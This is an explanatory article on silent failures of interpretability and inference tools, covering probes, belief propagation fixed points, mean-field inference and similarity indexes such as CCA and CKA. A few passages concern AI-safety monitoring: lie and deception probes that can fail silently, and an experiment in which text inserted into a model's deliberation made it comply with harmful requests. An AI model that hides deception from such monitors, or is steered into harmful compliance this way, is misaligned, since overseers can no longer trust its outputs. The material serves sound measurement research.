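# When Diagnostic Tools for AI Models Silently Return Uninformative Answers

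## What is a silent failure of a diagnostic tool?

Modern AI models are neural networks whose parameters are set by training rather than by a programmer. Nobody can tell from reading billions of parameters why a model gave a certain answer, or whether it contains information that does not appear in its output. Researchers therefore study models indirectly. Some tools analyze activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each position in the input. Others change the network or its input and record what happens to the output. Almost all of these tools are approximate, and almost all produce numbers, such as an accuracy, a score for each word, or a probability.

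A diagnostic tool fails silently when it returns a number that carries no information about the question the researcher asked, yet the program runs to the end, the value falls in its normal range, and no warning appears. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such measurement faults from a research programme on how language models refuse requests. The faults "return a plausible number instead of an error", and each looked like a finding at first.

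### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. Training the probe does not change the network. In a linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies to sabotage and deception, the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and training picks the weights that best separate labelled examples. All eight truth and lie detectors that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested are linear probes.

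An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, or of the network, contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by technique. Some remove a part, for instance by covering a patch of an image with grey, and measure how the output changes. Others compute a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in that part. Others fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour and use its coefficients as the scores.

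Ablation removes the activation of one component inside the network, and patching replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a different input. If the output hardly changes, researchers tend to conclude that the component plays no part in producing it.

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developers had left out one training example. Retraining the model without that example would measure the change directly, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. The influence function instead calculates the estimate from gradients and the curvature of the training loss. As Zhang and colleagues note, this calculation relies on a convexity assumption that large networks do not satisfy.

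An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Researchers compute it from the probability the model assigned to its own words, from how much its answers vary over repeated sampling, or from how much several separately trained models disagree.

### A formal definition

Take a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether a certain property is present in its activations. Write P₀ for the distribution of the tool's output when the true answer is no, and P₁ for the distribution when it is yes. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

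TV = ½ Σₓ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between a tool's output distributions, P₀ when the true answer is no and P₁ when it is yes, equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Any rule for turning the output into a yes or no has a false-alarm rate α (yes when the truth is no) and a miss rate β (no when the truth is yes). Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the smallest achievable α + β is 1 − TV, which a rule reaches by answering yes wherever P₁ is at least as large as P₀. Always answering no gives α = 0 and β = 1, a sum of 1, and flipping a coin gives the same sum. TV is therefore the most that any rule can lower α + β below the level of chance by using the output. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2.

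An output is uninformative about a question when this distance is close to zero. Consider two invented tools, each of which returns a reading of low, middle or high:

| Reading | Tool A, property absent | Tool A, property present | Tool B, property absent | Tool B, property present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

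For tool A the distance is ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the best rule is right 80% of the time. For tool B it is ½(0.02 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.02, and the best rule is right 51% of the time. A reading of "high" from tool A raises a user's confidence that the property is present from 50% to 87.5%, while the same reading from tool B raises it only to 51.6%. Tool B still returns all three readings in reasonable proportions, so nobody would suspect a problem from looking at a single reading.

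The definition is relative to a question, since tool B may be excellent at measuring something else. It also doesn't specify how close to zero the distance must be, and a small distance can still be useful when many readings are combined. A thousand independent readings from tool B would together give a verdict with roughly 79% accuracy, close to that of a single reading from tool A. Rerunning a deterministic tool on the same activations adds no information, however, and no number of readings helps if the distance is exactly zero.

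### Where the information went

A diagnostic tool's output can be uninformative because the data contain no information about the question, because no known efficient method can extract the information they do contain, or because this tool misses information that another usable method would extract. All three situations occur in a well-studied mathematical problem. Suppose a coin flip determines whether each pair among n people know each other, and then k of the people, chosen at random, are all introduced to one another. The problem is to determine from the resulting network alone whether it contains such a planted group, or "clique", and who belongs to it.

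Suppose n is one million. Random networks of that size contain accidental cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n, or 40, members. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls the range of k below this value "impossible" because no procedure, however slow, can reliably detect a planted clique that small. Mathematicians expect the same to be true of finding its members. A flat answer is correct in this range, since even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would end up close to the odds it started with. The tool needs no repair, but a reader may still mistake "cannot tell" for "no".

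Exhaustive search succeeds for cliques of more than 40 members, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial in n. The fast methods need a clique of the order of √n, here 1,000 people. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, reduced the required size to about 0.33√n for an algorithm that takes around n^2.37 steps, and to smaller sizes for slower algorithms. No polynomial-time method is known for cliques that are small compared with √n. This barrier is conjectured, not proven, but Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, base a public-key encryption scheme on it and a second hardness assumption. Their version of the conjecture resembles the definition above: for some clique size below √n, no algorithm within a set size limit answers "clique"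 more than one third more often on networks with a clique than on networks without. The total variation distance for the same pair of networks is near 1, because it allows for every rule, including those that would take too long to run.

The crudest way to look for a planted clique of 1,000 is to list the 1,000 people with the most acquaintances. Membership adds about 500 acquaintances to a person's count, but chance alone spreads the counts with a standard deviation of about 500, so many outsiders score higher than the typical member. By a rough calculation, the list contains about 18 members and 982 outsiders. For the question "does this person belong to the clique?", presence on the list has a total variation distance of about 0.017, slightly worse than tool B. The method still returns a full list of 1,000 names. A fast message-passing algorithm, which Kunisky and Mao credit to Deshpande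 and Montanari, recovers cliques as small as about 610 members from the same network.

A flat output can have three causes, each with a different remedy. If the data do not contain the answer, there is no remedy. If they do but no known algorithm can extract it, the researcher has to wait for a better algorithm. If another existing tool can extract it, the researcher can switch to that tool today. The researcher cannot tell from the flat output alone which case applies. Finding a method that works is enough to show that the tool was at fault, but showing that the data do not contain the answer takes a proof.

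### What an uninformative output looks like

The easiest silent failure to notice is a constant result. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the written deliberation of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, to find out whether its decisions could still change. Incriminating text made the model refuse harmless requests in all seven trials, while exculpatory text made it comply with harmful requests in none of seven. The asymmetry statistic was therefore 1.0, its maximum, with a confidence interval of width zero, and deliberation seemed able to push the model only towards refusal. But the interval had no width because resampling seven zeros always gives zeros, and the true rate of compliance could have been as high as 43%. The model's refusal of the harmful requests had already been at its ceiling. A series of progressively stronger texts changed six of ten refusals to compliance.

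When a tool returns its prior, the failure is harder to spot because the value looks like an estimate. Suppose 30% of a probe's training transcripts contain deception and the activations don't help distinguish them from the rest. The probe minimises its training loss by giving every transcript a score of 0.30. It will pass a calibration check, since 30% of the transcripts with that score are deceptive. If base rates differ by subject or source, the scores may differ too, yet contain no information beyond base rates the user could have looked up. Some inference algorithms, such as belief propagation, can similarly settle on their starting guess.

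A tool can also fail silently when its output varies from case to case and looks sensible, but tracks something other than the question. A lie detector might respond to the topic of a conversation rather than to lying. A heat map meant to show which pixels a network relied on may depend mostly on the picture rather than the network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), such maps can look plausible even when the network's weights are random. This kind of failure passes every check for suspiciously constant output. *The Dead Salmons* describes part of the problem as a mismatch between what a method measures and what a researcher claims from it. For example, a researcher might decode a concept from a network's activations and treat that as evidence that the network uses the concept.

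Bias, which in clinical research means a study's systematic tendency to push its estimate away from the true value, differs from silent failure because a biased output can still be highly informative. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos still separates heavy people from light ones. One of Reblitz-Richardson's six faults was a bias: a method for dividing a quantity among a model's components gave a total about three times too large, and correcting for a skipped normalisation step brought the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model met benchmark questions during training, shows the opposite pattern. With a badly chosen baseline, the share of real effects that the test caught fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while false alarms stayed at or below 5%.

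A fully reversed output is also informative if the user knows it is reversed. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near zero means that reversing the probe's output would make it almost perfect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. But if a probe is right in half of all contexts and reversed in the other half, and nothing indicates which context applies, then true and false statements produce the same mixture of readings and the total variation distance falls to zero.

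Ordinary noise spreads out the readings without erasing the difference between the two distributions, and averaging over fresh data gradually removes the noise. The line between noise and silent failure is not sharp, since Tool B is nearly useless with one reading but only noisy with thousands. Which description fits depends on how much data the researcher has.

### Power and controls

Statisticians express this through power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is present. In the notation above, power is 1 − β, and since 1 − β − α can never exceed TV, power can never exceed α + TV. A test built on one reading from tool B, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, therefore has a power of at most 7%. A null result is informative only when it is reported with the size of effect the test could have detected. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose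 software tools fail without notice, reports this size for its control experiments. One of them compared 114 pairs of runs and found a difference of 0.0 percentage points. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 17 points, so it would probably have missed a real effect of 10 points.

A power calculation assumes that the instrument works, and controls test that assumption. A positive control is a case where the researcher knows the effect is present, and a negative control is one where the researcher knows it is absent. Medicine has the most developed account of why a null result needs a positive control, in a guideline that regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States developed together. The FDA published it as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), and EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* still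 lists it as the current version.

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. The second problem is common, because patients may skip their pills, not have the disease, or get better on their own, leaving nothing for the drug to improve. Effective drugs for depression, anxiety and several other conditions regularly fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials.

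The guideline proposes adding a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, that is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has established nothing about either drug. Similarly, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain harm should ordinarily include another drug that does, to confirm that the trial could have detected the harm.

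Reblitz-Richardson got the two-drugs-fail outcome in a test on the language model OLMo-3. The test examined whether the direction in activation space that marks a refusal lies within the set of directions that mark moral content. A low score would have suggested that it does not. But the positive controls, moral directions that belonged in the set by construction, scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at the position where the model decides, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score at that position therefore could not be evidence that the refusal direction lies outside the set. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes labeling such negative results "not established".

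A tool can also fail silently after passing a positive control. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on emotion and audio, reports a physiological analysis that passed all its controls and found no effect. Only a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. A positive control with a strong effect shows that the tool can detect strong effects, but the effect being studied may be much weaker.

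The FDA guideline also notes that sloppiness in a drug trial tends to hide differences between treatments. Sponsors therefore have a strong incentive to run a careful trial when they want to show that a drug beats a placebo, but a much weaker one when they want to show that two drugs perform alike. A developer who hopes that a deception probe will find nothing has a similarly weak incentive to be careful, because sloppiness can also hide deception.

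## When does an inference algorithm return only its starting guess?

An iterative inference algorithm starts with a guess about hidden quantities, updates it until it stops changing, and reports the final values as its estimate. If updating leaves the starting guess unchanged, the algorithm stops at once and returns that guess. Such a guess is an uninformative fixed point. The best-understood example comes from finding hidden groups in a network, where physicists and mathematicians have worked out when an algorithm stays at such a point and when it moves away from it.

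### Hidden groups in a network

Suppose n people belong to q hidden groups of roughly equal size, and a researcher has only a list of who knows whom. In the stochastic block model, the standard mathematical version of this problem, two people know each other with probability a/n if they share a group and b/n if they do not. Dividing by n keeps the number of acquaintances per person steady as the network grows. The difficulty depends on the average number of acquaintances, d, and on how much one link reveals about a person's group, λ:

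d = (a + (q − 1)b) / q

λ = (a − b) / (a + (q − 1)b)

When λ is positive, each link acts as if it copied one person's group to the other with probability λ and otherwise gave the other person a group at random (Moore, 2017, *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*). At λ = 0, the links carry no information about the groups, and λ is negative when people mostly know members of other groups.

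An algorithm's score, or overlap, is the share of people it puts in the right group when its group names are matched to the true ones as favorably as possible. With q groups, guessing scores 1/q.

### How belief propagation passes messages

Belief propagation keeps two messages for every link, one in each direction. The message from person i to person j is a list of q probabilities. It estimates which group i belongs to, leaving out whatever the link between i and j would reveal. The algorithm works like this:

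1. Give every message random starting values.
2. To update the message from i to j, take each acquaintance k of i other than j. For each group t, compute b + (a − b)ψ(k→i, t), where ψ(k→i, t) is the probability of group t in the message from k to i. The result measures how well a link to k fits with i being in group t.
3. Multiply these numbers together over all such k, correct for the people i does not know, and rescale so that the q probabilities add up to 1.
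4. Repeat until the messages stop changing. Then combine all the messages arriving at each person, and assign the person to the most probable group.

As a formula, the update is

ψ_new(i→j, t) ∝ e^(−h_t) ∏ₖ [b + (a − b) ψ(k→i, t)]

where h_t is the correction for strangers, which keeps any one group from growing too large. Moore explains the omission of j as a way to avoid an "echo chamber", in which two people's estimates bounce back and forth and reinforce each other. The method is exact on networks without loops. Large sparse networks from the block model have very few short loops, so it should be nearly exact there too.

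If every message is 1/q, each factor in the product becomes b + (a − b)/q, which equals d for every group t. The correction is also the same for every group, so all groups get the same product, and rescaling returns 1/q. This holds for any network. At this fixed point, the algorithm returns the same probabilities for a network with strong groups as for one with none, so the total variation distance between the two results is zero.

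The argument holds only if everyone has the same expected number of acquaintances. Zhang, Moore and Newman (2015), in *Community detection in networks with unequal groups*, studied the case where members of one group know more people on average. Counting each person's acquaintances is then enough to guess their group better than chance. With four or fewer groups, the sharp threshold described below disappears, while with five or more it remains until the inequality between groups reaches a critical level.

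### When the starting guess is stable

Whether the algorithm stays at the uniform messages depends on what happens to small deviations. Write each message as 1/q + e. The factor for acquaintance k becomes d(1 + qλe), and to first order the whole update reduces to

e_new(i→j, t) = λ Σₖ e(k→i, t)

The correction for strangers removes any deviation that all messages share, leaving only those that vary from message to message. The sum has d terms on average. If these terms are independent with mean zero and variance v, the sum has variance dv and the new deviation has variance dλ²v. Each iteration therefore multiplies the typical size of a random deviation by |λ|√d.

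Deviations die out if dλ² is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The boundary dλ² = 1 is called the Kesten-Stigum threshold, after the two mathematicians who found it in 1966 while studying branching populations. Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, measured the growth factor on 48 simulated networks. On the 39 with dλ² up to 1.3, it matched |λ|√d to within 0.006.

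Here are two cases with two groups and three acquaintances per person:

| | a = 5, b = 1 | a = 4, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| dλ² | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Factor per iteration | 1.155 | 0.577 |
| Factor over ten iterations | 4.2 | 0.004 |

Growing noise alone would not be useful, but the part of the deviation that lines up with the true groups grows by a factor of dλ² per iteration, which exceeds the noise's factor of |λ|√d when both are above 1. In the first network, this part grows almost 18-fold in ten iterations and soon dominates the noise.

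In the second network, on average two of each person's three acquaintances are in that person's group, yet belief propagation ends up giving everyone a 50% chance of being in either group. Links in this network are only twice as dense within groups as between them. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* that with d = 3, this ratio must reach 3.73 before the algorithm can do any better.

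### Two groups: nothing to recover

With two groups, belief propagation fails below the threshold, but no other method can do better. Moore illustrates why with rabbits that pass on their color, and the same reasoning applies to networks. In both of the examples above, a person has about 3¹⁰, or 59,049, contacts at a distance of ten links. The expected number connected to that person by an unbroken chain of copied group labels is (dλ)¹⁰, which is 1,024 when a = 5 and b = 1, but only one when a = 4 and b = 2. The other contacts have random labels, and chance alone makes one label outnumber the other by about √59,049, or 243, which is enough to hide a surplus of one but not a surplus of 1,024.

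This argument only covers counting labels, and a cleverer method might do better. Decelle and colleagues conjectured that no method does when there are two groups. They based this conjecture, and a broader one about any number of groups, on calculations from statistical physics that they described as non-rigorous. Ghandali credits the proofs to later authors. Massoulié, and separately Mossel, Neeman and Sly, proved that efficient methods recover two groups above the threshold. Mossel, Neeman and Sly also proved that recovery below it is impossible. Bordenave, Lelarge and Massoulié, and also Abbe and Sandon, extended the result above the threshold to more than two groups.

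Below the threshold, a network still contains a little information about whether groups exist at all. By Moore's formula, the network with a = 4 and b = 2 has 4.67 triangles on average, compared with 4.5 in a random network with the same d. Counting triangles therefore distinguishes the two kinds of network only slightly better than chance. Making the network larger does not help, because both averages stay the same.

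A popular benchmark for community detection has four equal groups and 16 acquaintances per person, so by chance a person would have four acquaintances in their own group. The calculation shows that on very large versions of this benchmark, no efficient algorithm beats chance until that number is above seven. Before this threshold was known, according to Decelle and colleagues, researchers usually expected a good algorithm to succeed as soon as the number exceeded four, and they blamed failures on imperfect algorithms.

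### The hard window

With five or more groups, belief propagation can return its starting guess even though the network does contain the answer. Moore describes the case of five groups in which people know only members of other groups, known as planted coloring. Here λ = −1/4, so the Kesten-Stigum threshold lies at d = 16. As the average number of acquaintances rises, the situation changes three times:

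- **Below 12.8**, belief propagation always ends at the uniform messages.
- **Between 12.8 and 13.2**, a second, accurate fixed point exists close to the true groups. But the network also has exponentially many other groupings that fit about as well, as a purely random network would. An ideal reasoner would still prefer the uniform answer.
- **Between 13.2 and 16**, an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would find an accurate grouping. Belief propagation from a random start still falls back to the uniform messages, because only an exponentially small fraction of starting points lead to the accurate fixed point.
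- **Above 16**, the uniform fixed point is unstable and the algorithm reaches the accurate one.

In the hard window, from 13.2 to 16, exhaustive search succeeds but no known efficient method does. In *Uniqueness of BP fixed point for the Potts model*, Gu and Polyanskiy (2023) report that slow algorithms succeed below the Kesten-Stigum threshold for some networks with five or more groups, and for some with four groups if people mostly know members of other groups. The exact point at which a network no longer has enough information to recover the groups was still an open problem in 2023 for networks with five or more groups where people mostly know members of their own group.

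### Starting the algorithm at the known answer

A uniform output can reflect missing information or a stuck algorithm. In a simulation, the true groups are known, so a researcher can investigate which explanation applies by running the algorithm twice, once from a random start and once from the true groups.

Ghandali did this in October 2026 on networks of 50,000 people. In the five-group networks, people mostly knew members of other groups. The table gives the overlap that belief propagation reached:

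| Groups | dλ² | Random start | Start at the true groups | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.214 | 0.218 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.217 | 0.815 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.238 | 0.906 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.20 |

With two groups and dλ² = 0.5, the algorithm loses the right answer even when it starts there. It keeps most of the right answer when started there with five groups and dλ² = 0.88, but never finds it otherwise. The five-group case therefore has a second fixed point, which random restarts of ordinary length would not have revealed, however many were run.

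The check can mislead in two ways. First, a second fixed point does not prove that the data are enough to identify the true groups, since one also exists between 12.8 and 13.2 in Moore's example. The remedy is to compare the two fixed points by their Bethe free energy, an estimate of how much of the total probability each accounts for. Second, the run may be stopped too early. Ghandali also ran a Gibbs sampler, which reassigns one person at a time at random according to the model's probabilities. At dλ² = 0.80, a run started from the true groups still had an overlap of 0.557 after 2,000 passes, but the overlap was falling to chance level.

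A partial hint may not be enough to reach the better fixed point. *Phase Transitions in Community Detection* (Ver Steeg, Moore and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a simplified algorithm in which each message specifies a single group. The algorithm has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them, and the accuracy of the starting messages determines which stable point it reaches. Gu and Polyanskiy proved a related result for belief propagation on tree-shaped networks with a noisy clue about every node's group. Below the threshold, in the range where distant labels still carry information, sufficiently weak clues leave more than one fixed point. An algorithm that starts with only the clues can then return probabilities slightly different from the prior, so the output no longer looks flat even though a much better answer exists.

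Above the threshold the groups can be detected, but some methods still return a flat result. On the two-group networks with dλ² = 2, belief propagation reached an overlap of 0.895. A standard spectral method, which clusters people using the leading eigenvectors of the table of links, reached 0.503, because those eigenvectors concentrate on the few people with the most acquaintances. With five groups and dλ² = 1.5, belief propagation found the groups in about 50 iterations, while the Gibbs sampler was still at chance after 30,000 passes.

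A design choice as small as how to handle ties can make the algorithm fail. In the two-group version that Ver Steeg and colleagues studied, each person's message follows the majority of the messages they receive. If the algorithm breaks ties with a coin flip instead of reporting them, it fails whenever people average fewer than 1.849 acquaintances, even if no links run between the groups.

### What low-degree bounds prove

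Nobody has proved that the hard window is hard for every efficient algorithm. The main evidence that it is hard is a lower bound against low-degree polynomials. A table represents the network, with a one for each pair who know each other and a zero for every other pair. A low-degree method computes its estimates as polynomials of degree at most D in the table's entries. This class includes counts of triangles, paths and other small patterns, as well as D rounds of a linearized version of belief propagation.

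Ghandali builds on a theorem by Chin, Mossel, Sohn and Wein about whether two given people share a group. Suppose there are n people in q groups. Below the Kesten-Stigum threshold, the correlation between any polynomial of degree at most D and the true answer is at most a constant times √(q/n). For five groups and a million people, √(q/n) is about 0.002. The theorem allows D to grow as a small power of n, which covers patterns far larger than anyone would count in practice.

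This rules out a large family of fast methods without relying on any unproven assumption. The stronger claim, that no efficient algorithm works, is a conjecture. Many researchers believe that polynomials of degree around log n can match any polynomial-time algorithm on problems of this kind, but polynomial-time algorithms don't have to be low-degree polynomials. Even trimming a polynomial's output to the range of possible values generally takes it outside the class. In a small example that Ghandali solved exactly, trimming cut the error by up to 10%. That is far from an efficient algorithm that succeeds in the hard window, but it shows that the class excludes some easy improvements.

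The theorem applies only to networks drawn at random from the block model. In the form Ghandali uses, a must also be at least a fixed fraction of b, which excludes planted coloring, where a = 0. The theorem does not show that the problem is NP-hard, and Moore considers a proof of that unlikely.

Krzakala and Zdeborová proposed a broader hypothesis in 2009 that links a problem's hardness directly to the starting guess. Liu, Mohanty and Raghavendra (2021) examined it for a wide class of problems, including logic puzzles with a hidden solution, in *On statistical inference when fixed points of belief propagation are unstable*. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm and proved that it beats chance when the uniform guess is an unstable fixed point or not a fixed point at all. They left as a hypothesis the claim that no efficient algorithm can succeed when the uniform guess is a stable fixed point.

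### When the parameters are unknown

The calculations so far assume that the researcher knows a and b. In practice, researchers often have to estimate them too, usually with expectation-maximization (EM). Each round of EM runs belief propagation with the current values of a and b, uses the result to estimate the probability that each link joins two members of the same group, and recomputes a and b from those probabilities.

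At the uninformative fixed point, every link gets the same probability, a/(qd). The update then multiplies both a and b by the ratio of the observed average number of acquaintances to the assumed one. This corrects d in a single step but leaves the ratio of a to b unchanged, and therefore λ too. Ghandali proved that this happens on every network. A researcher who starts with too low a value of λ will therefore get the same value back, and the data will appear to confirm it.

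Ghandali tested this on 16 networks of 20,000 people, with true values of dλ² from 0.4 to 2.6. When the algorithm started from an assumed value of 0.5, its estimate of λ moved by less than 0.00001 in all 16 runs. When it started from 2.5, it worked well if there was a signal to find, and all eight runs with a true value of at least 1.3 recovered λ to within 0.009. But the six runs with true values of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 all settled between 1.06 and 1.09. This second failure is harder to spot because the estimate has moved away from its starting value and so appears to come from the data.

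In the runs that got stuck, the final probabilities still contained some information about the correct groups when the true value was at least 1.3. They differed from the prior only in about the fifth decimal place, but with two groups, picking the slightly more likely group for each person was correct for 60% to 94% of people. Rounding the output to three decimals would have erased this information.

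### Uninformative outputs that do not look flat

Some methods, unlike belief propagation at its uniform fixed point, produce a detailed answer even when there is nothing to find. Moore gives the example of a random network with 300 links and no communities. A program that looks for the division into two equal halves with the fewest links between them finds one that only 38 links cross, which looks like convincing evidence of two communities. A second run finds one that 36 links cross, but the two divisions disagree about which nodes belong together about half the time.

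Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to look for structure in any large table of numbers, has the same weakness. Suppose each of n people has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and σ is the list of these values. For every pair, the researcher has a noisy measurement of the product of their values. The measurements form a matrix

X = (s/n) σσᵀ + Z

where s is the signal strength and Z is symmetric random noise with variance 1/n in each off-diagonal entry. PCA takes the eigenvector v of X with the largest eigenvalue as its estimate of σ. Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari (2018), in *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models*, give the size of that eigenvalue for large n: it is 2 when s is at most 1, and s + 1/s when s is larger.

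The accuracy of PCA follows from how the largest eigenvalue changes with s. This eigenvalue is the maximum of vᵀXv over all vectors v of length 1, so its derivative with respect to s is (v·σ)²/n at the maximizing v. That is the squared overlap between the estimate and the truth, which runs from 0 to 1. Above s = 1 the eigenvalue is s + 1/s, so the squared overlap is 1 − 1/s², which is 0.75 at s = 2 and 0.17 at s = 1.1. Below s = 1 the eigenvalue stays at 2, so the squared overlap is zero. The change at s = 1 is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold. Probes trained on too few examples have their own detection threshold.

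PCA returns a full list of n numbers in all three cases. The eigenvalue offers a clue, since pure noise would produce a value of 2. But at s = 1.1 the eigenvalue is only 2.009, so near the threshold the difference is easy to miss in a finite sample.

Variational inference can go further and attach confidence to an answer that has nothing to do with the truth. It replaces a complicated probability distribution with the closest one of a simpler kind. In the most common version, naive mean field, the simpler distribution treats all the hidden values as independent. For the ±1 problem, it describes person i by a single average mᵢ between −1 and 1, and chooses these averages to minimize

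F(m) = −(s/2) mᵀXm − Σᵢ h(mᵢ)

where h is the entropy of a coin with average mᵢ, and the diagonal of X is set to zero. The honest answer when the data say nothing is m = 0. The slope of F is always zero there, so m = 0 is an uninformative fixed point. Whether the algorithm stays there depends on the curvature, which is the matrix I − sX. Since the largest eigenvalue of X is 2 when s is at most 1, the smallest curvature is 1 − 2s. This turns negative at s = ½, and beyond that point m = 0 is no longer a minimum.

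No method can recover anything about σ until s exceeds 1, so the flat answer is correct when s is between ½ and 1. But the algorithm leaves that answer and settles on one made of noise. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that in this range, for large n, its guesses are right no more than half the time, while its own probabilities imply a higher accuracy, by a margin that does not shrink as n grows. Belief propagation has the opposite problem in the hard window, where the flat answer is too stable.

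Ghorbani and colleagues found the same fault in topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of a few topics. They simulated collections with two topics and started the algorithm very close to the uninformative answer, in which every document is an even mixture. Even when the signal was far too weak for any method to recover the topics, the algorithm moved away from this answer and reported distinct topics with uneven mixtures, unrelated to the true ones. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions exactly and the algorithm had the correct parameters, so a poor fit between model and data cannot explain the result. Better optimization would not help, because the fault lies in the function that the algorithm minimizes.

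A more accurate function does help. In naive mean field, each person's estimate influences the others and then feeds back into itself, which belief propagation avoids. The Thouless-Anderson-Palmer free energy, from the physics of disordered magnets, includes a term that corrects for this feedback. In the ±1 problem, the term adds s² to the curvature at m = 0, so the smallest value becomes 1 − 2s + s², or (1 − s)². This is positive for every s below 1, so the flat answer stays stable as long as it is correct. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the same correction removes the instability in topic models, though they had tried it only on synthetic data and thought a reliable method would need more work.

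## Which measures of similarity and shared information are capped by sample size?

To find out whether two neural networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, researchers run both on the same n examples and compare the activations of a layer from each. These activations form two tables, X and Y, with one row per example and one column per neuron. A similarity index turns the two tables into one number, usually between 0 and 1. If there are too few examples for the number of neurons, that number can depend almost entirely on the sizes of the tables rather than on the networks.

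### Layers wider than the number of examples

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of X's columns that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of Y's columns. Its result stays the same if X becomes XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that no index with this property can distinguish between layers that are at least as wide as the number of examples. The property otherwise seems sensible, because the network's next layer could cancel the change from X to XA by multiplying its own weights by A⁻¹.

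Let s be such an index, and let X and Y be tables with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n. Suppose that in each table no row is a weighted sum of the others, and let Z be any third table. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). The proof has three steps:

1. Add p − n rows to X, perpendicular to its existing rows and independent of each other. This gives a square, invertible table X′. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
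2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y. Since A does not affect the index, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With 1,000 prompts and a layer of 4,096 neurons, CCA finds perfect correlations between the layer's activations and a second set of values, Y, even if Y comes from a network with random weights or is a table of random numbers. The total variation distance between the distributions of CCA's results in these cases is exactly zero.

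Kornblith and colleagues also tested the indexes on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights, then used each index to match the layers of one copy with those of another. Two versions of CCA were right 1.4% and 10.6% of the time, while guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. The widest layers had about 16,000 neurons and the comparison used 50,000 images, so CCA failed at widths well below those the theorem covers. CCA did much better on translation models, matching 85% to 95% of the layers in a comparison that used 75,804 words and word pieces.

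On the image classifiers, centered kernel alignment (CKA) matched 99.3% of the layers. CKA compares examples rather than neurons. For each network, it first subtracts every neuron's average and takes the dot product of each pair of examples' activations. This gives an n × n table, K for one network and L for the other, of how alike the examples are to that network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

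CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor does not change CKA, but most other invertible maps do, so the theorem does not apply to CKA.

### Why CKA drifts towards 1

CKA has a different problem, which comes from the diagonals of the two tables. Suppose both layers have d neurons and all activations are independent random numbers with variance 1. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an example with itself, which is about d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d random products, with a typical size of √d. The n diagonal entries add about nd² to each of the three sums in the formula. The off-diagonal entries, of which there are about n², add n²d to each sum in the denominator but nothing on average to the numerator. Two unrelated layers therefore score about

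nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,000 examples, that value is 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.8 at 4,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a similar formula that allows the two widths to differ.

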